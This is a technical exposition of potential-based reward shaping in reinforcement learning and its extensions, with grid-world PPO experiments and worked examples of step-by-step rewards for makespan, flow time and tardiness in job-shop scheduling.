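A potential describes how good a situation is, but people on a shop floor often know what to do in a situation and not what the situation is worth. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the theorem in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well. If the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and then $a'$ in $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a).$$

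The sum along a path telescopes as before, but the action values now shift by $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs from action to action. The agent therefore has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it compares actions. In position 4 of the example, suppose a designer recommends moving right by giving that action a potential of 30 and moving left a potential of 0. The shaped values are $100-30=70$ for right and 79.1 for left, so an agent that compared them directly would move left. Adding the potentials back gives 100 for right and 79.1 for left, so the agent moves right.

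Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may also change while the agent learns, for example because the designer derives it from an estimate that improves. The extra reward is then

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\Phi_t(s_t).$$

If a state's potential changes during learning, the amount subtracted when the agent leaves the state must equal the amount added when it entered. If the potential was 5 when the agent arrived and the designer raises it to 8 before the agent leaves, the program must still subtract 5. Subtracting 8 would penalize the agent 3 points for passing through that state, and the telescoping sum would no longer work. The potentials must also stay within fixed bounds if the task never ends, and the final potential must be zero if it does.

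### Turning any bonus into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to combine the two extensions so that a designer could use any bonus and keep the guarantee. They give an example of the problem they wanted to avoid, in which an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the extra reward without discounting is $1-1=0$, so the action gets no encouragement.

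Their method works backwards from the bonus. Call the designer's bonus $B(s,a)$. Alongside its ordinary action values, the agent learns a second set of values $\Phi(s,a)$ using $-B$ as the reward. Once these have settled, they satisfy

$$\Phi(s,a) = -B(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')],$$

and therefore $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]-\Phi(s,a)=B(s,a)$. Used as a changing potential, $\Phi$ gives the agent an extra reward that equals the designer's bonus on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that the action values shift only by the initial potential $\Phi_0$. If $\Phi$ starts at zero, there would be nothing to add back, and the agent could simply choose the action with the highest value.

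In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in this calculation. The shift equals $\Phi_0$ only for the first state and action the agent encounters. At time $t$ it is the current potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$, which differs between actions and is no longer zero. The problem is partly visible in the equation for $B$, because an agent that receives the designer's bonus on average, without any correction, is learning from the original reward plus an arbitrary bonus. The agent in the 20-by-20 grid therefore had no guarantee behind it and did well because the advice to move right or down was good.

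Behboudian and colleagues tested this with bad advice, giving the agent an extra point for every move away from the goal. The grid had four squares, the reward at the goal was 1, and the discount factor was 0.3. The published method settled on a policy that was not optimal, and more exploration early in training did not help. When the agent added $\Phi_t$ back before choosing an action, it found the shortest route.

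But even with good advice on the same grid, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. According to Behboudian and colleagues, this happens because a positive bonus makes $\Phi$ more and more negative over time, while the agent has learned its action values with older, less negative potentials. Adding the latest potential therefore overcorrects and makes the recommended actions look worse than they are.

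They propose a different method that leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary action values from the original reward and stores the values learned from the advice separately. When it chooses an action, it adds the advice values to the ordinary ones, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, it uses only the ordinary values, so bad advice can delay learning but not change which policy is optimal. With good advice, this agent learned faster on the small grid, the large grid and cart-pole. The length of the phase-out is a weak point, though. On the small grid, 50 episodes worked best for good advice and 5 for bad advice, but a designer who knew the advice was bad would not use it.

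### Shaping as a different starting point

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that, for a common kind of learner, potential-based shaping does nothing that a different set of starting values wouldn't do. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step with reward $r$, it moves the entry by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error

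$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

Suppose two learners have the same experiences. One receives the original reward plus the shaping reward and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives only the original reward but starts each entry at $\Phi(s)$. On the first step, both have the error $r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, because the potentials enter through the reward for the first learner and through the table for the second. Both therefore change the entry by the same amount, so their tables still differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, and the same argument applies to every later step.

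In the four-position example, let both learners move right from position 2 with $\alpha=0.5$. The shaped learner receives $-1+2.4=1.4$ and raises its entry from 0 to 0.7. The other learner starts with values of 3 for position 2 and 6 for position 3. Its error is $-1+0.9\times6-3=1.4$, so it raises its entry from 3 to 3.7. A learner with neither shaping nor special starting values would lower its entry from 0 to −0.5, which would temporarily make moving right look like a mistake.

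The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions based only on the differences between the action values in a state. Wiewiora notes that nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions work this way, including taking the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. He extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to similar methods.

The speed-up therefore comes from the designer's estimate of what each state is worth. The shaping rewards add no information about the shop beyond what was already in the potential before training began. The learner has less to correct if the estimate is good, but has to unlearn it first if it is poor.

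The level of the estimate also affects how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. Finding the goal for the first time can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but only polynomial time if they are too high and the outcome of every move is certain. With high starting values, every action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, which drives it towards those it hasn't tried. A potential that underrates the states can therefore leave the best policy unchanged but make the agent very slow to find it.

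When an agent stores its value estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends using the potentials as the initial values instead of adding a shaping reward. A large shop has too many states for a table, so the agent estimates values with a neural network. The network has no table entries to fill in, and his proof no longer applies.

### What has a proof in 2026

Bahrpeyma reviews work up to August 2026 and identifies which of these guarantees hold when the extra reward changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee holds if the potential follows a fixed schedule and time counts as part of the state. It also holds if the potential is based on a running summary whose next value depends only on its current value and the latest step. But many recent methods derive the potential from the agent's own value estimates or its current policy. The theorem then applies only to an enlarged problem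 whose state includes the learner's inner workings, and Bahrpeyma warns that this implies nothing about the original task.

A changing potential also causes difficulty for the many agents that keep old steps in memory and learn from them repeatedly. If a program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the correct form at that moment. But the agent is then solving a series of slightly different problems as the potential changes, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it will learn.

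Researchers have also proved guarantees for extra rewards that don't start out as potentials. A 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues can give the agent any bonus, as long as it subtracts the full amount, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. With $\gamma=0.9$, a bonus of 1 requires subtracting about 1.69 five steps later. Their 2025 method adjusts the bonus using the agent's value estimates instead of requiring a later subtraction, so that an action that is worse under the original reward also looks worse with the bonus. This guarantee holds only if training settles on a stable policy.

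All of these results concern which policies are best, and far fewer address how fast an agent learns. Bahrpeyma lists a 2003 analysis in which Laud and DeJong looked at the number of decisions between an action and the first reward that is informative about it. If shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical part of the task rather than the whole task. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for one method of exploration, certain shaping rewards reduce the experience an agent needs. Neither result guarantees that a potential written for a particular factory will make its agent learn faster.

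## What the guarantee does not cover during training

The theorem on potential-based shaping guarantees only that the added reward doesn't change which policy is best. A factory that trains a dispatching agent gets whatever policy the agent has reached when training stops, which may be far from the best one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover the speed of learning, and that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. The theorem also doesn't limit what the agent does during training.

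### One algorithm, two grids and 160 runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured both effects by changing the reward while keeping the learning algorithm and its settings the same. They chose their main comparisons and statistical tests before the experiments began. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that collects fresh experience, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions slightly more likely. A neural network called the critic predicts the expected outcome.

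The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of wall or lava with a single opening. The map changed every episode. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward, while reaching the goal within 324 steps earned a reward of up to 1, with faster routes earning more. The agent saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around it and had no memory.

Two of the extra rewards came from potentials that rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. A third rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal but gave no penalty for moving away. Each combination of reward, task and view had ten runs of three million steps. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which would be 1 for an agent that always succeeded from the start and 0 for one that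 never succeeded.

| Reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Goal and straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Goal and shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Goal and progress-only bonus | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly helped. Its advantage over the goal reward alone was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499), but the evidence was much stronger with the smaller view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on the lava task. It significantly slowed learning on the wall task with the smaller view, even though both potentials satisfy the theorem.

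The difference seems to come from finding the opening. With the larger view, agents trained on the goal reward alone soon learned to avoid lava. By the end of training, about 2% of their episodes ended in lava and 22% ran out of time, and 88% of these timeouts ended on the wrong side of the line. The shortest-path potential rewards steps towards the opening, while the straight-line potential can reward steps towards a barrier. A scheduling potential based only on a job's remaining processing time would have a similar weakness, because it ignores the queues the job still has to pass through.

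None of the 20 runs with the progress-only bonus learned the task. This bonus doesn't come from a potential, and an agent can collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth between two squares. Doing so forever is worth about 2.0 after discounting, roughly as much as going to the goal and collecting the bonus on the way. In episodes that ran out of time, the agent collected 11.0–11.5 in bonuses before discounting, compared with 2.05–2.50 under the straight-line potential.

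### Why stepping into lava earned a reward

The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, including in lava. An agent that steps into lava from state $s$ therefore receives an extra reward of $-\Phi(s)$, which is positive when $\Phi(s)$ is negative. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives an extra reward of 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

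Over a whole episode, reaching the goal is still better than stepping into the lava. The discounted extra rewards add up to 1 either way, and only reaching the goal earns the task reward. An agent that keeps going collects the rest of its extra reward later, in smaller amounts. But at the start of training, the critic's estimates do not yet include those later amounts, so the immediate 0.5 counts as a gain.

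Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would therefore cause more deaths early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the goal reward alone, 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 53.3% under the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. The straight-line potential may have done worse because it also led agents towards the lava, but the experiment did not separate the two causes. The progress-only bonus had the lowest death rate, 7.7%, because its agents spent their time going back and forth.

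Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to deter the agent by lowering the potential next to the lava. With the larger view, this had no detectable effect on learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. It is a poor deterrent because, under the formula, an agent that enters a square whose potential has been lowered by 0.118 loses about that much, but gets 0.118 back when it steps from there into the lava. The lower potential also penalises the agent for approaching the opening, which is in the same line as the lava.

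### The reward left over on every step

The shaping reward for an ordinary step has two parts:

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma-1)\Phi(s').$$

The first part measures progress. The second part remains even if the agent turns on the spot or bumps into a wall, and it is positive when the potential is negative. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that stays near the start receives about 0.01 from the second part on every step, or 3.24 over a 324-step episode. An agent that succeeds in 20 steps receives only about 0.1 from it. Waiting gives no advantage in the full discounted return, but PPO learns from short stretches of experience, and the software also rescales the rewards.

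This seemed to explain why three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the wall task with the smaller view, although all ten runs without shaping did. The failed agents moved in loops. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time collected a total reward of 2.51–2.77 before discounting, more than the 2.11–2.14 for episodes that reached the goal.

To test the explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end. Standing still then brought a small penalty instead of a small reward. But two of the ten new runs still never learned, and agents looped about as often as before. So the leftover term can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

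The shift also had a drawback. With a shortest path of 12 moves, the last square before the goal now had a potential of about 0.92, which the shaping term subtracted from the reward on the final step. The task reward for a 20-step route is about 0.94, so the net reward for reaching the goal was almost zero. The agent had received the offsetting reward on earlier steps, but a new critic's estimates don't reflect that either. After 500,000 steps, half of the runs with the shifted potential still succeeded in fewer than 5% of training episodes.

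One untested explanation is that the critic cannot fully account for the potential. If it predicted the original value minus the potential exactly, shaping would not change the errors PPO learns from. A table of values, as in Wiewiora's proof, can represent that difference for any potential. This critic may not be able to, because the potential depends on the agent's position in the whole grid and the critic receives only the nearby squares as input. Rescaling the rewards is another possible cause.

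These results come from two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not tune the settings for each reward. They calculated the shortest-path potential from the full map, so its benefit may come partly from information the agent couldn't see. They chose the shift experiment after seeing the failures. The difference between three failures and two in ten runs could easily be due to chance.

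### When a constant shift helps

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, had found that a constant shift could make a large difference to other algorithms. Suppose that every entry in a Q-learning table starts at $Q_0$. The first update raises an action's value only if its reward, including shaping, satisfies

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)>(1-\gamma)Q_0.$$

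A useful potential should make early updates raise the agent's estimates of steps in the right direction and lower its estimates of other steps. But if every step has a reward of −1 and all Q-values start at zero, a good step with a shaping reward of 0.5 still has a negative total reward, so the agent lowers its estimate of that step and tries something else. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, adds $b$ to the shaping reward for every step between non-terminal states. If $b=(1-\gamma)Q_0-r$, where $Q_0$ is the initial Q-value and $r$ is the reward per step, the first update raises the estimate of such a step when its original shaping reward is positive and lowers it when that reward is negative.

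Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with a potential based on the true distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting values. When every step cost 1, runs with the matching shift either succeeded very quickly or failed completely. With $\gamma=0.95$, that shift lowers the potential by about 20, so any ending adds a reward of about 20. Their program also set the potential to zero when time ran out, and some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had stopped. Like the lava, these endings gave a high immediate reward despite being bad outcomes.

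The shift also helped a neural network in Mountain Car, a standard task where a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the potential was the car's speed. Only $b=0$ and $b=1$ solved the task reliably over ten runs, and $b=1$, which cancels the step penalty, worked best. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's shift put their potential between 0 and 1, the same range that Müller and Kudenko started from, yet PPO still did poorly. Matching the shift to the rewards is therefore worth trying, but it doesn't always work.

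Even a correct step can have a negative shaping reward when the potential is large. If the potential is the number of operations completed and $\gamma=0.99$, completing the 201st operation earns $0.99\times201-200=-1.01$. Doing nothing earns −2, so completing the operation is still better, but an agent that has not yet tried doing nothing has no lower reward to compare with the −1.01.

### Potentials that are exact or that the agent supplies

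A better potential doesn't always solve the problem. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO agents to act as a broker in a trading game whose best strategy is known. They used the exact optimal value of each state as the potential, which is in theory the best choice.

Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57 over five matched pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three pairs improved. Agents without shaping averaged about −6 or −7, while the known strategy earned 0.13. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, but the agents clearly did not recover the best strategy. In a separate test, Wong and Campajola multiplied the reward by 100, which can't change the best policy, and every run got worse.

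A designer usually doesn't know the optimal values. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant $\eta$, as the potential. It proves that tabular learning converges if $\eta$ lies between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the upper limit is only about 0.005.

Adamczyk and colleagues then tested values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 10 with neural networks on 40 Atari video games, so the proof did not cover any of these runs. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in six. These counts overstate the method's benefit, because they picked the best of six values of $\eta$ for each game and compared it with a single baseline. On a simulated humanoid robot, they found no statistically significant improvement.

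The method gives the agent no new knowledge of the task. Adamczyk and colleagues showed that, for one simple learning rule, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $1+\eta$ and dividing the reward by the same number. Some of the gain may therefore come from a change in the learning rate that a designer could have made directly, although their Atari agents used a different learning rule.

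### An earlier comparison on a running robot

Jeon, Heim and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) that faster learning was not the main benefit of potentials on a complicated task. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, with extra rewards for an upright body, a certain height and symmetrical legs. One version gave these rewards directly at every step, and another used them as potentials.

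The potentials made learning only slightly faster. But the results varied less between training runs, with a variance of 0.946 compared with 1.905 for the direct rewards, and were much less sensitive to the designer's choice of weights. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its original value, large direct rewards made the agent give up running performance to earn them. The lower sensitivity could matter more than speed to a designer who would otherwise spend weeks adjusting weights.

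They got these results by breaking the theorem's conditions. Including the discount factor in the shaping term made training unstable, so they left it out, giving up the formal guarantee for more reliable training.

### Breakdowns and live equipment

Suppose a dispatching agent's potential is minus the estimated number of hours until a batch is finished, each step takes one hour, and $\gamma=0.99$. With 30 hours left, the agent receives a shaping reward of $0.99\times(-29)+30=1.29$ for an hour of normal progress. If a machine breakdown ends the episode, the terminal potential is zero and the agent receives $0.99\times 0+30=30$. Assigning a lower potential to states where the machine is overheating would only increase the shaping reward for a breakdown.

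The penalty for a breakdown therefore belongs in the original reward. The designer could raise it until it outweighs the 30, but this would also change the objective, perhaps so much that the agent leaves a machine idle to avoid any risk. It is usually better to let the episode continue. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) treats a breakdown as a period when the machine is unavailable, after which work resumes. If a breakdown adds six hours to the estimate in the example, the shaping reward is $0.99\times(-36)+30=-5.64$, so the shaping penalizes the agent when the breakdown occurs.

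Preserving the best policy does not justify letting an agent learn on live equipment. Bahrpeyma recommends assessing separately whether shaping preserves the objective, whether learning stays stable, and whether the information behind the shaping stays accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. A factory should also count the failures during training. Over half of the straight-line agents' episodes ended in lava during 500,000 steps of training. At one dispatching decision a minute, that many steps would take a factory almost a year.

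Failures during training do little harm in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (Kröger, 2026), for example, describes scheduling agents trained in a simulated coating process with machine breakdowns. If an agent must continue learning on the real line, fixed rules outside the reward should block dangerous actions, because a penalty can teach the agent to avoid breakdowns only after it has caused some.

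## Paying step by step for a result known only when the schedule is finished

For several factory objectives, a designer can divide the final reward into parts and give the agent one part after each decision, instead of adding a separate shaping reward. This is safe if the parts always add up to the objective, apart from a constant that is the same for every schedule. The designer can check this by adding the rewards over a whole schedule. All the sums in this section are undiscounted, because with discounting most of them would no longer match the objective.

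### Makespan as a rising lower bound

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that builds a job-shop schedule one operation at a time. The makespan becomes certain only when the last operation has its place, but a lower bound on it is available from the start. Operations already in the schedule have fixed completion times. For the others, the bound assumes that each starts as soon as the previous operation of the same job ends, as if no machine were ever busy. The latest completion time under this assumption is the bound $H(s)$, and the reward for a decision is the amount by which the bound falls:

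$$R_t = H(s_t) - H(s_{t+1}).$$

In practice the bound only stays the same or rises, so each reward is zero or negative. When the rewards are added up, all the intermediate bounds cancel. Once the schedule is complete, the bound is the makespan $C_{\max}$, so the total is

$$\sum_t R_t = H(s_0) - C_{\max}.$$

The initial bound $H(s_0)$ depends only on the jobs, so the schedule with the highest total reward is the one with the shortest makespan.

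In a small example, two jobs each visit machine 1 and then machine 2. Job P needs 2 hours on machine 1 and 1 hour on machine 2. Job Q needs 1 hour on machine 1 and 10 hours on machine 2. Without waiting, P would finish at hour 3 and Q at hour 11, so the initial bound is 11. The table shows two schedules, one with Q first on machine 1 and the other with P first.

| Decision | Q first | Bound | Reward | P first | Bound | Reward |
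|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q on machine 1, hours 0–1 | 11 | 0 | P on machine 1, hours 0–2 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | P on machine 1, hours 1–3 | 11 | 0 | Q on machine 1, hours 2–3 | 13 | −2 |
| 3 | Q on machine 2, hours 1–11 | 11 | 0 | P on machine 2, hours 2–3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | P on machine 2, hours 11–12 | 12 | −1 | Q on machine 2, hours 3–13 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | | | −1 | | | −2 |

The totals are 11 − 12 = −1 and 11 − 13 = −2, as the formula requires. But the penalty in the second schedule comes one decision late. The mistake was to start P first, yet that step earned 0, and the agent loses 2 points only when it places Q, which by then can't start any earlier. The penalty is late because the bound doesn't account for competition for machines. A bound that also used the time at which each machine becomes free would rise to 13 as soon as the agent placed P on machine 1, so the penalty would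 directly follow the mistake. The totals would stay the same. A tighter bound can therefore give the agent earlier feedback without changing which schedule is best.

Zhang and colleagues' reward is also a case of potential-based shaping. Suppose the original reward is $-C_{\max}$ at the end and zero before that. Let the potential be $-H(s)$ in every state except the final one, where it is zero. On every step but the last, the shaping reward is then $H(s_t)-H(s_{t+1})$. On the last step, the shaping reward is $H(s_t)$ and the original reward is $-C_{\max}$. Their sum is again $H(s_t)-H(s_{t+1})$, because the bound equals the makespan once the schedule is finished. The theorem therefore applies, and it would apply to any estimate that equals the true makespan at the end, even if the estimate weren't a lower bound.

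This design is still in use. *RESCHED* (2026) applies it to flexible job shops, where an operation can run on any of several machines, and calculates the initial bound from the fastest machine for each operation. *Scalable Production Scheduling* (2026) instead gives a final reward based on how close the makespan is to a theoretical lower bound, and adds a shaping reward with the potential $-\lambda\,\text{Spread}(s)$. Training did not converge reliably without the shaping reward. Over a full schedule, the shaping rewards add up to $\lambda[\text{Spread}(s_0)-\text{Spread}(s_T)]$, so they are guaranteed to leave the makespan goal unchanged only if every finished schedule has the same spread or the program sets the final potential to zero. The paper treats the shaping as harmless because it is a difference of potentials, but that guarantees it only when one of these conditions holds.

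### Flow time as a charge for every job in the shop

Total flow time accumulates while the shop runs, so a step-by-step reward for it needs no bound or estimate. If the agent loses 1 point per hour for every job in the shop, its total penalty once all the jobs have left equals the total flow time. This is the area under the curve of the number of jobs over time, which also appears in the proof of Little's law. With $n_k$ jobs in the shop during an interval of length $\Delta t_k$, the reward is $-n_k\,\Delta t_k$.

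In the three-job example from the first section, three jobs are in the shop for the first 2 hours under the order A-B-C, two for the next 4 hours and one for the last 6. The total penalty is $3\cdot2+2\cdot4+1\cdot6=20$, which equals the total flow time. For C-B-A it is $3\cdot6+2\cdot4+1\cdot2=28$.

The program has to multiply the number of jobs in the shop by the elapsed time. If the penalty at each decision were just the number of jobs, every order would get the same total, $3+2+1=6$, and the agent could not learn which order is better. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a reward from 2021 that can have this problem, minus the number of jobs waiting at each step. If every step lasts one hour, the rewards add up to minus the total waiting time in hours. Since a job in the shop is either waiting or in process, total waiting time equals total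 flow time minus total processing time, so minimising it also minimises flow time when processing times are fixed. If a step is one decision, however, the sum does not measure waiting time.

Even with steps of equal length, the waiting-job reward would not minimise makespan. In the example with P and Q, starting with Q gives completion times of 11 and 12 hours, a total flow time of 23. Starting with P gives 3 and 13, a total of 16. An agent penalised for jobs in the shop will start with P, because the total flow time is lower, and finish the batch an hour later.

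### Tardiness as a charge for late jobs

When the objective is total tardiness, the agent loses 1 point per hour for each unfinished job past its due date. A job finished six hours late adds a penalty of 6 points, and a job finished on time adds none. If some customers matter more, the designer can multiply each job's penalty by a weight, and the sum becomes the weighted tardiness.

The program must start penalizing a job at its due date, which often falls between two decisions. In the order A-C-B, the agent makes decisions at hours 0, 2 and 8. Job C is due at hour 6 and finishes at hour 8. A program that only counted late jobs at each decision would count none at hour 2, when C is not yet due, and none at hour 8, when C is already finished, so it would give no penalty for C's two hours of tardiness.

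With an hourly penalty, the agent still gets no signal of a delay until the job is late, perhaps long after the decision that caused it. The lower-bound method helps here too. It takes the earliest completion time still possible for each job and adds up the tardiness these times imply. The reward at each step is the negative of any increase in that total. In the three-job example, the total starts at zero because C could still finish exactly on time. If the agent starts with A, C can't finish before hour 8 and the reward is −2. If it takes B next, C can't finish before hour 12 and the reward is −4. The two penalties add up to the final tardiness of 6.

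A factory that reports the share of orders delivered on time could subtract 1 point from the agent's reward when a due date passes with the job unfinished. These penalties add up to the number of late jobs. Like the on-time share itself, they give the agent no reason to hurry a job that is already late.

### The scheduled-area reward

Some published rewards resemble the makespan, but no obvious formula connects the two. The additions below are an independent check of the published formulas, and the papers do not report them unless the text says so.

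Tassel, Gebser and Schekotihin (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling*, reward the agent for filling the schedule without gaps. After each decision, the agent receives the processing time of the operation it placed, minus the idle time that accumulates across all machines before the next decision. Tassel and colleagues describe this objective as different from minimising the makespan but closely related to it. They support this with plots from training, in which the makespan falls as the reward rises.

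The relation is closer than they suggest. Let $P$ be the total processing time of all operations and $m$ the number of machines. Between the start and the end of the schedule, the machines have $m\,C_{\max}$ hours between them, and they spend $P$ of these working. Idle time is therefore $m\,C_{\max}-P$, and the rewards add up to

$$P-(m\,C_{\max}-P)=2P-m\,C_{\max}.$$

In a standard job shop $P$ is fixed, so maximising this sum is the same as minimising the makespan. The total is $28-24=4$ with Q first and $28-26=2$ with P first. Tassel and colleagues trained without discounting, so the identity applies to their return, and the relation in the plot must hold on each instance.

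The identity holds only if the program counts idle time on every machine until the last job ends. If the program stopped counting when a machine finished its own last operation, the agent would instead minimise the sum of the machines' finishing times. It could then choose a schedule that frees two machines an hour earlier but finishes the batch an hour later.

The reward would also fail in a flexible job shop, where $P$ depends on the agent's choices. Suppose an operation takes 2 hours on a fast machine and 5 on a slow one. Choosing the slow machine raises $2P$ by 6. In a shop with five machines, an extra hour of makespan lowers the reward by only 5, so the agent would choose the slow machine even if the schedule finished an hour later. Penalizing idle time alone doesn't solve this, because idle time is $m\,C_{\max}-P$, which slow work still reduces. Penalizing increases in the makespan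 itself would avoid the problem.

On ten standard instances with 30 jobs and 20 machines, Tassel and colleagues' agent found schedules with an average makespan of 2,203 after at most ten minutes of training on each. The optimisation program OR-Tools averaged 2,058, a rule that prioritises the job with the most work remaining averaged 2,449, and Zhang and colleagues' agent averaged 2,604. Zhang and colleagues' agent had a harder task, because it had trained only on other, randomly generated instances. Tassel and colleagues' simulator also excluded many poor decisions, which could account for much of the improvement over Zhang and colleagues' agent, since the same rule had averaged 3,193 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

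### Paying again for what the schedule already contains

The rewards that add up to makespan all measure a change, such as the rise in a bound or the idle time since the last decision. Some other designs reward the quality of the whole partial schedule after every decision, so whatever happens early is counted many times.

Burdett and Corry (2026), in *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing*, describe two step-by-step rewards for flexible job shops. The first is the partial schedule's makespan before the step minus its makespan after, $C_{\max}(s)-C_{\max}(s')$. The second is minus the whole partial makespan after the step, $-C_{\max}(s')$. They call both myopic because each reflects only the immediate outcome. Without discounting, this criticism is unfair to the first reward. An empty schedule has a makespan of zero, so the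 first reward adds up to minus the final makespan, $-C_{\max}$, and an agent that maximises its total reward has reason to look ahead.

The second reward does change the objective. With Q first, the partial makespans after the four decisions are 1, 3, 11 and 12, for a total reward of −27. With P first, they are 2, 3, 3 and 13, for a total reward of −21. The agent therefore prefers P first, even though that schedule takes 13 hours instead of 12. Its total reward is higher because the long operation is scheduled later, so the 10 hours count in fewer of the partial makespans.

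Burdett and Corry also consider adding a weighted bonus to this reward:

$$R=-C_{\max}(s')+\lambda f(s,a).$$

The bonus $f$ could be the share of operations completed, the share of processing time completed, or minus the idle time in the partial schedule. None of these choices fixes the problem with adding up $f$ over all decisions. An operation that finishes early would count as progress at every later decision, which favours quick operations, and an early gap would reduce the reward again after every later decision. Rewarding the change in progress would be harmless, since progress goes from 0 to 1 in every completed schedule. Burdett and Corry also list a reward of this form, $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ is a general state score.

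In their experiments, the choice of reward made little difference. They used tabular Q-learning on 18 benchmark instances to compare rewards based on changes in makespan, partial makespans and the ratio of completed operations, and concluded that further work on shaping was unlikely to be fruitful. This is weak evidence about rewards for two reasons. First, they reported the best schedule found at any point in training, because the final policy often failed to reproduce it, and an agent with a misleading reward can still find a good schedule in 20,000 attempts. Second, the agent seems to have seldom returned to a state it had already visited. On the largest instance, 40,000 episodes of 387 operations make about 15.5 million decisions, and the table ended up with about 29 million states. If most states appear only once, the agent can learn little about them from any reward.

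### What a direct comparison found

*Reward Shaping for Job Shop Scheduling* (2024) compared several of these rewards in one configurable simulator. According to the summary by Nasuta, Kemmerling and colleagues in *Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling* (2025), no reward was best across a wide range of instances, but dense rewards based on machine utilisation tended to give shorter makespans than a makespan reward given at the end.

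They also give figures for a benchmark with ten jobs and ten machines. After 2.5 million training steps, the scheduled-area reward had reached a makespan of 975. A final reward of minus the makespan divided by a lower bound had reached 1,216. A third reward, designed to carry the scheduled-area idea over to a different simulator, had reached 1,147. After each decision it pays the utilisation of the partial schedule,

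$$\frac{\text{processing time scheduled so far}}{m\times\text{makespan so far}}.$$

At the end of the schedule this ratio is $P/(m\,C_{\max})$, which is highest for the shortest makespan. But the agent receives the ratio after every decision, so a longer schedule can earn a higher total reward. The table compares this reward with the others on jobs P and Q.

| Reward | Total with Q first (12 hours) | Total with P first (13 hours) | Preferred first job |
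|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the lower bound | −1 | −2 | Q |
| Change in partial makespan | −12 | −13 | Q |
| Scheduled area | 4 | 2 | Q |
| Minus the partial makespan, after every decision | −27 | −21 | P |
| Utilisation so far, after every decision | 2.17 | 2.21 | P |

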